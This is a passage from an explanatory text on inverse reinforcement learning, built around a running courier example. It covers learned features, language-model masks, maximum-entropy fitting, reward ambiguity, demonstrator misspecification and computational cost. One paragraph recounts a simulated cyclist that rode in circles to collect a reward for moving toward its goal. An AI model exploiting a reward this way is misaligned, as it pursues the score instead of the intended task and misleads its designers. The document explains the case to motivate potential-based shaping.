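It is less clear whether the selected features are semantic. In the HalfCheetah reward, the largest term is forward velocity, which makes sense because the robot has to run forward. When Baimukashev and colleagues doubled its weight, the average velocity rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and when they halved it, the velocity fell to 0.09, though the spread was about as large as the averages. But another of the 12 terms multiplies one state variable by the square of a different one, which is easy to compute but which few people could interpret. The method is also untested on human demonstrations and real robots, and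 does not yet work with images.

### Features taught by people

A user often knows which feature the robot is missing, even if the engineer didn't. For example, a person might push a robot arm aside when it is about to carry a cup over a laptop. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way for users to teach the robot the missing feature, using feature traces.

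1. The robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push. If they explain it well, it adjusts their weights. If they don't, it asks for feature traces.
2. The person moves the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. She repeats this from different heights and in different directions.
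3. A small neural network φ learns to score states so that the score falls along each trace.
4. The robot adds φ to its reward with a weight of zero, uses the original push to adjust that weight, and plans again.

The training in step 3 never asks the person for exact values. It treats the probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′ as

P(s > s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)),

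and adjusts φ to make the order of the states in the traces as probable as possible. It also treats the starting points of all traces as equal to one another, and likewise the end points, so that the scores are comparable between traces. One trace provides many comparisons. The average trace in the experiments had 39 states, which makes 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, although neighboring pairs carry much the same information.

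Bobu and colleagues first taught six features to a real seven-joint robot arm, including distance from the table, whether the cup was upright, and distance from a person. On 10,000 test states, many of them far from the traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The hardest feature, staying out of the space between two objects, was learned only roughly. The network also had trouble when its input included both positions and orientations, because of accidental correlations between them, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. This meant a person still chose part of the input.

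They then compared the method with deep IRL, which learned a neural network reward from up to ten demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot started with two features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third. Deep IRL also received the two starting features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 states, longer than the traces. The reward learned with feature traces was closer to the true reward at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). Its error kept falling as data increased, while deep IRL's error showed no such trend.

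The robot's behavior improved much less than the accuracy of its reward did. The reported test statistics imply that the choice of method accounted for about 36% of the otherwise unexplained variation in reward error, but only about 2% of such variation in the quality of the planned motions. This is probably because a somewhat inaccurate reward often still ranks the best path first.

A user study tested whether people other than the inventors could teach features. Because of the pandemic, the 12 participants dragged a simulated arm with a cursor. After practicing on one feature, they taught three others with ten traces each. Their features had far lower errors than untrained features. They did not differ significantly from expert-taught features (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Rewards that used the participants' features were more accurate than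 deep IRL rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

These conditions were favorable because all participants had a technical background and the researchers told them which feature to teach. A real user would have to work out which feature is missing, and might not know how to demonstrate something as vague as comfort. In their 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues also had people teach every feature from scratch. The method still beat deep IRL most of the time, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

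A person can also point to relevant features without moving a robot. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two examples they prefer and which features of an example they like. In simple choice problems, this method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than asking only for the preferred example. The method assumes that the features already have names.

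### Features filtered by a language model

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions in ordinary language to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In its experiments, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers: the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the other objects. For each demonstration, a language model (GPT-4o) receives the user's instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and produces a mask, m, that marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0).

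The simplest way to use a mask would be to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but then a single mistake by the language model deletes information the reward needs. Hwang and colleagues instead penalize the reward network for responding to irrelevant numbers:

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|.

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, given the instruction, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to number j. If number j is relevant, 1 − mⱼ is zero and there is no penalty. If it is irrelevant, the penalty equals the change in reward that the noise caused. Training minimizes the usual IRL loss plus a constant times this penalty. The network can therefore still use a "masked" number if the demonstrations strongly suggest that it matters.

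In simulation, Hwang and colleagues defined preferences with five semantic features, such as distance from the laptop and orientation of the mug. Each feature could count positively, negatively or not at all, which gives 242 preferences, excluding the one in which no feature counts. They measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two trajectories. A network that received the same instructions without a mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the masked version. A network with the irrelevant numbers set to zero needed up to 33% more demonstrations than the masked version.

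Even with clear instructions, about 21% of the numbers the language model marked as relevant in its masks were irrelevant, although it never missed a relevant one. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", the share of false marks rose to 47%, and the model missed 9% of the relevant numbers. To help with vague instructions, another model (GPT-5) compared the demonstration with the shortest path and suggested what the user had meant. It was right 76% of the time. With these suggestions, the share of false marks fell to about 30%, but the share of missed numbers rose to 12%.

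On a real robot arm, with demonstrations from two experts, the trajectory selected using the masked reward lost 45% less true reward than the one selected using the unmasked network. With perfect masks, it lost 59% less, so the language model's mistakes noticeably reduced the improvement.

Masked IRL reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it doesn't produce a reward on semantic features. The five named features served only to define the simulated users' preferences. The learned reward is a neural network that takes the 19 raw numbers as input, so it has no weight for "distance from the laptop" to inspect. The mask can also select only from what the state already contains, so it can't help if a user wants the robot to move more slowly when the mug is full but no sensor measures how full it is.

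### When the feature that matters is missing

Suppose the courier avoids pedestrian zones only because every pedestrian street in her town is cobbled, and cobbles shake the parcels. Her score for a trip drops by 1 point for each minute and by 3 more for each minute on cobbles. The company doesn't record the road surface, so the robot's reward has only total minutes and pedestrian minutes as features. With a weight of −3 on pedestrian minutes, it reproduces her preferences perfectly, so testing it on more of her trips would reveal nothing wrong.

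The company then sends the robot to a town where the pedestrian streets are smooth and some ordinary roads are cobbled.

| Route | Total minutes | Pedestrian minutes | Cobbled minutes | Courier's score | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, old town | 10 | 4 | 4 | −22 | −22 |
| B, old town | 14 | 0 | 0 | −14 | −14 |
| D, new town | 10 | 4 | 0 | −10 | −22 |
| E, new town | 14 | 0 | 0 | −14 | −14 |
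| F, new town | 10 | 0 | 4 | −22 | −10 |

With D and E open, the courier would take D, but the robot takes E and wastes four minutes. With E and F open, she would take E, but the robot takes F and shakes the parcels. A cloned policy with the same two inputs would make the same mistakes. A clone trained on camera images could respond to the cobbles or to the signs at the entrance to the zone, and the recordings from the old town would not be enough to tell which it was using.

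Most of the methods above would not catch the problem. A selection algorithm that tests features one at a time would give cobbled minutes and pedestrian minutes identical scores, because the two are equal on every recorded trip. Feature traces could teach the robot about cobbles, but the robot asks for them only when its features fail to explain what a person does, and here they do explain it. Bobu and Peng call this case "feature confusion" in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* and describe it as an open problem. An instruction to avoid cobbles would reveal the courier's reason, but the robot could follow the instruction only if something measured the road surface.

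Adding cobbled minutes to the list is necessary but not sufficient. In the old town's records, the two features always have the same value, so the demonstrations determine only the sum of their weights, −3. They fit equally well whether the zone gets all of that weight, the cobbles get all of it, or each gets half. An even split still makes the robot take the detour, because route D then scores −16 and route E scores −14.

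A demonstration in which the two features differ helps separate their weights. If the courier visits the new town once and takes D when E is open, then −10 plus four times the zone's weight must be greater than −14, so the zone's weight is above −1. Since the two weights sum to −3, the weight on cobbles must be below −2. One trip is enough to attribute most of the combined penalty to the cobbles, but only because someone had recorded the road surface.

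## How a reward is inferred, and why demonstrations do not settle it

A company that has its list of features and its courier's recorded trips still has to work backward from the trips to the weights. The usual starting point is the same kind of weighted sum as in the courier's reward, now with k features,

r(s) = w · f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s).

Over a whole trip, this adds up to each weight times the trip's total for that feature.

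### Matching the demonstrator's feature totals

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng showed how an agent can do about as well as an expert without finding the expert's weights. Under a linear reward, two policies with the same average feature totals earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. These averages are called the policy's feature expectations, written μ(π). On days with A and B open, the courier's feature expectations are 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 10 = 13.2 total minutes and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 pedestrian minutes.

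A near match is good enough. If μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations and ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector, then

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖.

Suppose the robot takes B 82.5% of the time. It averages 13.3 minutes and 0.7 pedestrian minutes, which is a distance of 0.14 from the courier's averages. If the true weights have a length of at most 1, its average score is within 0.14 of hers. If their length could be 100, the scores would only be guaranteed to be within 14 points, which is too loose to be useful, so Abbeel and Ng bound the weights. They also allow for a reward that isn't quite linear. The possible shortfall then grows in proportion to the largest error in the linear formula, so if the formula leaves out the courier's slight fondness for a bakery, the shortfall can grow only a little.

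In longer tasks, the totals usually include a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so a feature counts γ times as much after one step, γ² times as much after two, and so on. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) gives the example of a maze with colored squares, where the features are the amounts of red, green and blue and γ is 0.75. Demonstrations that stay mostly on the left side might have totals of 0.5, 3 and 0.5. The learner looks for a policy with those totals, but the policy doesn't have to visit the same squares.

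Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a match by alternating between guessing a reward and planning for it:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

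The loop provably ends, and 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the result to hold with probability 1 − δ. With five features (k = 5), 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and a permitted shortfall ε of 10% of the largest possible total reward, that is about 5,300 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, so an easy task may need far fewer.

The guarantee covers only performance. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward. It returns a collection of policies, each best for a different guess at the weights, so a company that wanted a single reward to read and reuse would not have one. A person can pick one policy, or the robot can draw one at random at the start of each episode, in proportions that reproduce the expert's totals. On A-or-B days, the collection would contain "always A" and "always B", drawn 20% and 80% of the time.

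### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart and colleagues saw two problems in the earlier methods. First, in most tasks many mixtures of policies match the same totals, and feature matching provides no basis for choosing among them. Second, wide-margin methods fail when the demonstrator is inconsistent, because no weights can make B clearly better than A and also account for the days when the courier took A.

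Their model drops the assumption that she always takes the best route. It gives each trip the probability

P(trip) = e^(reward of the trip) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(reward) over all the trips she could have taken. Trips with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a trip about 2.7 times as likely. Of all the probability distributions that match the demonstrated feature totals, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no preference among trips beyond what the totals require.

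Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded trips as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight, is

demonstrated feature totals − predicted feature totals.

If the courier spends less time in the pedestrian zone than the model predicts, the zone's weight has to fall. Learning stops when the model's feature expectations match hers, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies to the fitted model.

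Predicting the totals takes most of the computation in each round. Ziebart and colleagues work backward from the destination, because two choices at each of 40 junctions already make about a trillion trips, too many to list. At each junction they add up e^(reward) over all the ways to finish the trip from there, which gives the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the depot then gives the expected use of each street, and multiplying by the streets' features gives the predicted totals. The learner adjusts the weights and repeats the two passes. Where actions have random results, the method is only approximate because it assumes randomness has little effect on behavior.

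The model applies its noise to whole trips, while other models apply it to single actions. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths between two places, two of which share their first turn. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that chooses turn by turn, based on the best reward available after each turn, gives the separate path one half and the other two a quarter each. Trip-level noise fitted the Pittsburgh taxi data a little better. Its predictions matched 78.8% of the route distance, compared with 77.3% for the turn-by-turn model.

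### Solving for the courier's weights

When B and C are open, neither enters the pedestrian zone and C is two minutes shorter. The model's odds of C over B are therefore e^(−2w₁). The courier's odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, so

w₁ = −ln(1.5) / 2 ≈ −0.203 per minute.

When A and B are open, the odds of B over A are e^(14w₁ − 10w₁ − 4w₂) = e^(4(w₁ − w₂)). The courier's odds are 4, so w₁ − w₂ = ln(4) / 4 ≈ 0.347 and

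w₂ ≈ −0.549 per pedestrian minute.

The second weight is added to the first, so a minute in the zone subtracts 0.752 points, 3.7 times as much as a minute elsewhere.

The gradient loop reaches the same weights, but the weight on minutes first moves in the wrong direction. Suppose there are equal numbers of the two kinds of day, both weights start at zero, and each step changes a weight by 0.1 times its gradient. With zero weights, the model chooses between the two routes with equal probability. On A-or-B days it averages 12 minutes and 2 pedestrian minutes, against the courier's 13.2 and 0.8, and on B-or-C days it averages 13 minutes against her 12.8. The gradient is +1.0 for minutes and −1.2 for pedestrian minutes, so the first step makes the weight on minutes positive, as if she preferred longer trips. The weight on minutes comes back down only as the weight on pedestrian minutes falls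 and begins to account for her detours. It turns negative after about a dozen steps, and after 100 steps both weights are within 0.01 of the solution.

The fitted model also makes predictions for days with A and C open, which the records do not cover. It predicts odds of 6 to 1 for C, or 86%. A model with one score per route and no features would predict the same, because the odds multiply (4 × 1.5). The features become useful for a route the courier has never used. A new 11-minute route with one minute in the zone would score −2.78 against −2.43 for C, so the model predicts that she would take C on 59% of days when choosing between the two.

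These calculations assume a noise level of 1. If the model used e^(reward / 2), the weights would double to −0.405 and −1.099 and every prediction would stay the same. The records determine the ratio of the two weights, but their size depends on the noise level, which someone has to choose.

### Other rewards that fit just as well

Now suppose the company has records only from A-or-B days. They supply one equation, w₁ − w₂ = 0.347, for two unknowns. Every pair of weights with that difference fits perfectly, including a pair that describes a courier who likes long routes:

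| Weight per minute | Extra per pedestrian minute | Takes B over A | Takes C over B | Takes a zone-free 30-minute route over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.203 | −0.549 | 80% | 60% | 3% |
| 0 | −0.347 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.1 | −0.247 | 80% | 45% | 86% |

Data from a million more days with a choice between A and B would make the estimate of 0.347 more precise but still would not determine the two weights. Total minutes plus pedestrian minutes happens to be 14 on both routes, so adding the same amount to both weights raises both scores equally. For B and C the sums are 14 and 12, so the same change raises their scores by different amounts, which is why days with a choice between B and C do determine the weights.

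Other kinds of reward ambiguity do not depend on such accidents. Any behavior is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, so a learner that only has to find a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal can correctly return zero. The maximum-entropy model excludes that answer for this courier, because with zero reward it would predict a 50% probability for a choice she makes 80% of the time. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves every ranking unchanged.

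A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced as a way to give a learning agent hints. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and for every move from state s to state s′ add

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The best policies stay the same. With γ = 1 the reason is easy to see, because the additions along a trip cancel, apart from the value of Φ at the end minus its value at the start, and those are the same for every route from the depot to the customer. Let Φ be 5 in Market Square and 0 elsewhere. The courier's reward then contains 5 points for entering the square and a loss of 5 for leaving it, and her choices are exactly what they were. An engineer who saw only the first of those numbers might conclude that she loves the square, which is a difficulty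 for anyone who wants to explain a decision by its rewards.

The subtraction prevents an agent from gaining reward by repeatedly moving toward the goal and away again. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal and did not penalize riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step loses 1 point and a step toward the goal earns a bonus of 3, so a step forward and a step back gain 1 point in total. A potential function subtracts the 3 points on the step back, so the two steps lose 2 points, as they would without the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse: without further knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than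 potential-based shaping and positive rescaling can make a different policy optimal.

A learner often knows more about how its environment behaves, and with that knowledge, more rewards fit the same demonstrations. If a drawbridge is down half the time, a reward that adds 1,000 points when the courier finds it down and subtracts 1,000 when she finds it up averages zero. Including this reward doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the bridge is still down half the time.

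How much ambiguity remains depends on how the learner assumes behavior follows from reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that, if the noise level is known, a noisy demonstrator's complete policy determines the reward up to shaping and changes of the drawbridge kind, neither of which affects how the reward ranks policies. A perfect demonstrator reveals less. If the courier always took B, the records would show that w₁ is greater than w₂ but not by how much.

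Using a short list of features removes much of this ambiguity. Weights on total minutes and pedestrian minutes cannot express a bonus for entering Market Square, so most shaping terms are ruled out. But the table above shows that a serious mistake is possible even with two features.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Everything so far has assumed some rule that leads from the courier's reward to her choices. Nobody can observe that rule either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when a learner has to infer it along with the reward. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward into behavior, with whatever biases and errors the person has. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For a courier with fixed habits, all of these pairs fit every choice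 she makes:

- She plans perfectly, and she is rewarded for doing exactly what she does in each situation and for nothing else.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her habits regardless of any reward.
- She always picks the worst option, and her reward is a penalty for doing exactly what she does.

Any reward fits a demonstrator's behavior, since one can always define a planner that turns that reward into the behavior. Recording her in more situations does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the learner knows her complete policy. They add that a robot cannot hedge either, because whatever it does, some reward that fits her behavior makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

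Scientists usually handle this problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Adding one instruction, to apply p to R, turns a program for any pair into a program for the policy. So no pair's program can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But each of the three strange pairs above is the policy plus a few lines of code, so its program is very close to the minimum length. And adding two minus signs to any sensible account of the courier gives an opposite account of almost the same length, in which she wants to be slow and annoy pedestrians but fails every time.

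They also argue that the sensible account is longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to include that difference. This claim about length is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples of people and cultures that disagree about what is rational. The argument about the opposite reward does not depend on it, but that argument does assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the true account is the shortest program.

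No working IRL system considers as wide a range of explanations as the learner in this proof. The maximum-entropy model assumes a single planner, which favors higher rewards, so it can never infer that the courier is a failed saboteur. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such methods do well on many well-specified problems, but point out that this assumption about the planner does not come from the data. They call it a normative assumption and observe that people must share many of them, because people routinely judge one another's aims and errors and often agree.

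### When the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong

It is reasonable to assume that people are roughly rational, with some random noise, but a small departure from this assumption can change the weights a great deal. Suppose the courier sometimes forgets that route A exists and takes B without thinking. If she forgets half the time and takes B on 60% of the other mornings, the records still show B on 80% of days. Solving again with the odds from the mornings when she remembers gives a pedestrian weight of −0.304, where the ordinary model gives −0.549. If she forgets three quarters of the time, the same records imply that she chooses A on 80% of the mornings when she remembers it. Her weight on pedestrian minutes is then +0.144, which means she likes the zone.

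A policy cloned from this courier is unaffected, because it copies the 80% whatever the cause. A robot that only matches her feature totals in the same town is also unaffected. A wrong reward does little harm if it is used only for imitation, but it does real harm if someone takes it as a statement of what the person wants. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction.

Skalse and Abate examine how wrong the inferred reward can be when the model is slightly off. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Several of their results are discouraging:

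- **Behavior.** For the standard noisy models, no difference in behavior is so small that it guarantees a small error in the reward. One courier who takes B 51% of the time and another who takes it 49% of the time behave almost identically, but their rewards rank the two routes in opposite orders.
- **Discount rate.** If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong γ, the guaranteed error can be no better than 0.5, which they call very large.
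- **Dynamics.** The same holds if the learner has slightly wrong probabilities for the results of actions.

A wrong noise level, by contrast, is harmless on this measure, since it only rescales the reward.

The result about discounting follows from shaping. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 can add 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward without changing any of its predictions. If the courier's real rate is 0.98, the added term no longer cancels, and each arrival in state s′ leaves an extra 0.01 × Φ(s′). With Φ at 1,000 in Market Square, the learned reward includes a false bonus of 10 points per visit. A wrong probability for the drawbridge has a similar effect. If the bridge is down 51% of the time and the learner assumes 50%, the rewards of plus and minus 1,000 average +20 instead of zero. Nobody knows a person's discount rate to two decimal places, and published estimates vary widely.

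These theorems show what a learner cannot rule out, not what usually happens. The imaginary bonus appears only if the learner picks a reward with enormous canceling terms, and a learner with two features, or one biased toward small weights, would not. Skalse and Abate say that limiting the allowed rewards may avoid some of their results, provided the true reward is still among them. Their measure also ignores scale, so it counts the 49% and 51% couriers as opposites, although someone that close to indifferent loses very little by taking the other route. The forgetful courier is more troubling because her weights are simple, her records look ordinary and the error is large.

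### Narrowing the set

One remedy is to watch the demonstrator in several environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites two studies that found less ambiguity after combining behavior from several tasks. The B-or-C days reduced the ambiguity about the courier in the same way. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi data also had this advantage, since one set of weights had to explain trips to many destinations.

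Variety also helps detect forgetfulness, but slowly. On days with A and C open, the ordinary model predicts that the courier takes C 86% of the time. The version of her who forgets A on three mornings out of four would take C 82% of the time. The company would need about 350 such days for that gap to reach even two standard errors, and it would first have to suspect forgetfulness.

Researchers have therefore tried to improve the model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes two approaches: adding known human biases by hand and learning the model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call one attempt to learn the model promising. It starts from a noisily rational planner with many adjustable parameters and adapts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. The starting point acts as a normative assumption,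 since the search begins with planners that are close to sensible.

Another remedy is to collect a different kind of evidence. The company could show the courier both routes on a map and ask which she prefers, so that forgetting a route could not affect her answer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* argues for combining sources because each may carry information about the reward that the others lack. But inferring a reward from answers also requires a model of how people answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

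A learner can also keep the set of all rewards that fit the demonstrations, called the feasible set. It then needs a rule for choosing a policy from that set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by the rule they use. Some pick an arbitrary reward from the set, which often fails in new settings. Others choose the policy whose worst result over the set is least bad, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. The rest average over the set. Averaging is convenient because a policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the best policy on average is the best policy for the average reward, or centroid.

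An average depends on how one weights the candidate rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that the common choice, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. They derive weightings without that bias, along with formulas for the centroid. An unbiased average can still be unreasonable. Suppose the company knows only that the courier prefers B to A, so that w₁ is greater than w₂. If both weights can be anything from −1 to 1, the weighting favors neither route in advance, and the centroid of the weights that fit is +⅓ per minute and −⅓ per pedestrian minute. A robot that plans with these weights chooses B over C because B takes longer. If the company adds the assumption that nobody likes a longer delivery, the centroid moves to −⅓ and −⅔, and the robot chooses C.

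*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a feasible set to several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared upper limit on how far her average reward falls short of the best possible. The method keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within her limit, and it needs no formula for how people make mistakes.

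The courier example shows how a worse demonstrator can help narrow the range of possible weights. If scores are measured in minutes, w₁ is −1. The weights found earlier then put w₂ at about −2.7 and make B worth 6.8 minutes more than A. The courier takes A on a fifth of days and so loses 1.4 minutes on average. If the company declares that this average loss is at most 1.6 minutes, w₂ must lie between −3 and −0.5. Suppose a second courier takes A half the time and loses 3.4 minutes on average, with a declared limit of 3.5. If B were more than 7 minutes better than A, she would lose more than 3.5 minutes on average. So w₂ must be at least −2.75, which narrows the range to between −2.75 and −0.5.

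Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set, and that a new demonstrator is guaranteed to shrink it if she spends enough time in situations the others did not visit and her declared shortfall is small compared with that time. They also bound how badly a policy could do if it is optimal for a reward left in the set. The bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behavior, even when no single one does. A second bound does not require any demonstrator to be near optimal, as long as each badly wrong reward would put at least one of them over her limit. The worse courier exceeds her limit for weights below −2.75, but only because that limit is close to her real loss.

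In some constructed cases, the first bound can be made as small as one likes, but a maximum-entropy method and a method that learns from rankings of the demonstrators both still return a reward that is wrong by a fixed amount. A maximum-entropy learner tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes. Experiments in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model agreed with the theory, and the new method did better than the baselines.

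Some ambiguity still remains. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so no demonstrator exceeds her limit under it, and it stays in the set however many people the company records. Kim and colleagues have to add further conditions to exclude it. The company also has to get the limits from somewhere other than the recordings. If it declares a limit of 3 minutes for the worse courier, whose real loss is 3.4 minutes, the set shrinks further and no longer contains the true weights.

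## What going through a reward costs and saves

To test a guess at the courier's weights, a learner has to work out how an agent with those weights would behave, which means solving a new planning problem for each guess. Cloning has no such step. A learned reward can still save resources overall, but only if it needs fewer examples or saves work later, when the agent acts or its goal changes.

### The planning inside the fitting

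Suppose a delivery problem has 1,000 states, 5 actions in each state and a horizon of 100 steps. A backward planning pass starts at the last step. For each step, state and action, it adds the immediate reward to the value of the next state, which makes 1,000 × 5 × 100 = 500,000 updates. If the weights settle after 200 changes, with a new planning pass for each, planning takes 100 million updates. The maximum-entropy loop also makes a forward pass each time, which adds further computation.

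For cloning, 500 demonstrations of 100 steps each contain 50,000 actions. Training a network on them for 200 passes takes 10 million predictions, a tenth of the other figure.

The two figures are in different units, though. A table update takes a few additions, while one prediction from a network with 10,000 parameters takes about 10,000 multiplications, so the neural clone requires more arithmetic in total. But a problem this small doesn't need a network. A tabular clone only requires counting how often the demonstrator took each action in each state, which takes one pass through the 50,000 recorded actions. When both methods use tables, going through a reward takes about 2,000 times as many operations as cloning.

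The backward pass covers every state, including those the demonstrator never went near, so its computation grows with the number of states. A robot arm with seven joints, each at one of ten angles, has 10 million states. With 5 actions and 100 steps, a single pass takes 5 billion updates. The computation for cloning depends on the size of the recordings and of the network, not on the number of states.

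Planning of this kind also requires knowing the dynamics. A learner that doesn't know them has to find good behavior by trial and error for each new guess at the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the worst case with a tree in which the agent picks one of several branches at every step and only one of the final leaves gives a reward. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. A standard IRL learner guesses a reward and then searches for the leaf that scores under that guess, which can mean trying every leaf, or about 9.8 million of them with five branches and ten steps. A policy cloned from the expert always goes left and needs no search.

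### Making the planning cheaper

Demonstrations show where a good policy spends its time, and a learner can use that to shorten its search. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* proposes starting practice runs from states in the demonstrations. In the tree, a learner that starts one step from the end has five leaves to try. Once it has a policy for the last step, it can start two steps from the end, and so on backward. The paper proves that the amount of practice needed is then polynomial in the horizon T, while the standard method's worst case is exponential in T.

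In exchange, errors can compound again, because a learner that practices only from the expert's states may get little practice in the states its own early mistakes lead to. In the worst case, its shortfall grows with T², as a clone's does, while the shortfall of standard IRL grows in proportion to T. A combined method, FILTER, starts some runs from the expert's states and the rest from the normal starting point.

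Practice can still help when its worst case is no better than cloning's. In the paper's example, which has three rows, the agent can move up, move down or stay level at each step and must keep to the top two rows. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose the second-step policy sometimes slips down a row and all later policies stay level. A clone copies the expert's first step, so a slip at the second step leaves it in the bottom row for the rest of the episode. A learner that practices with its own later policies finds that moving up first is safer, because the same slip then only takes it back to the middle row.

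In tests on simulated walking robots and mazes, FILTER outperformed both standard IRL and cloning in four of five environments. Starting half the runs from the expert's states worked best for walking, and starting all of them there worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning already matched the expert on the walking tasks, so the researchers made them harder by sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one. FILTER also needs a simulator that can start from any state, because a real robot arm can't be restarted in some states, such as with a cup in mid-fall.

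Another way to reduce computation is to plan over a sample of the possible trips. A car can steer and accelerate in infinitely many ways, so the maximum-entropy model's sum Z over all possible trips cannot be computed exactly. Rosbach and colleagues approximate it with the roughly 4,000 candidate maneuvers that their planner already generates in every cycle. They use the candidates closest to the human's driving as the demonstrations.

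In a later system, described in *Planning on the fast lane*, Rosbach, Li and colleagues (2020) take the planner out of the learning loop. They run it once before training, with random weights, and store the candidate plans with their feature totals. A hand-tuned planner served as the demonstrator, and an hour of its simulated driving gave about 17,000 planning cycles with about 2,500 candidates each, or some 42 million stored plans. Learning then consists of rescoring these plans with new weights, which takes 15 multiplications per plan.

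The stored plans limit what the learner can find, because the planner discards low-scoring plans as it searches, and with random weights it may discard good ones. In the 2019 experiments, starting from an expert's weights instead of random ones gave candidates 7% closer to the human's driving. Rosbach and colleagues therefore suggest refreshing the store as the weights improve, which requires some further planning.

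### Acting, and changing the goal

In use, a cloned network runs once per decision, or 100 times for a trip of 100 steps. An agent with a reward may do less work per decision. In the small delivery problem, it can work backward once from the last step, store the best action for every state and step, and then look up each decision. If a street closes, it repeats the calculation, which takes another 500,000 updates.

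A car cannot store a table for every traffic situation, so it has to plan as it drives. It runs 17,000 planning cycles an hour, or almost five a second. Scoring 4,000 candidates on 12 features takes 48,000 multiplications, far fewer than one pass through a typical network. But the planner also has to generate the candidates and work out where each one leads, and it uses a graphics processor for this. A clone skips that work, but the planner can reject a candidate that breaks a safety constraint before the car acts on it.

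Learning a reward saves the most work when the goal changes. If the company decides to keep its robots out of pedestrian zones more strictly, it makes the reward's weight on pedestrian minutes more negative and runs one backward pass. If it had cloned the policy instead, it might have to record up to 500 new demonstrations and train again.

| Small delivery problem | Neural clone | Learned reward |
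|---|---|---|
| First fit | 10 million predictions | 100 million updates |
| Each change of goal | 10 million predictions, up to 500 new demonstrations | 500,000 updates |

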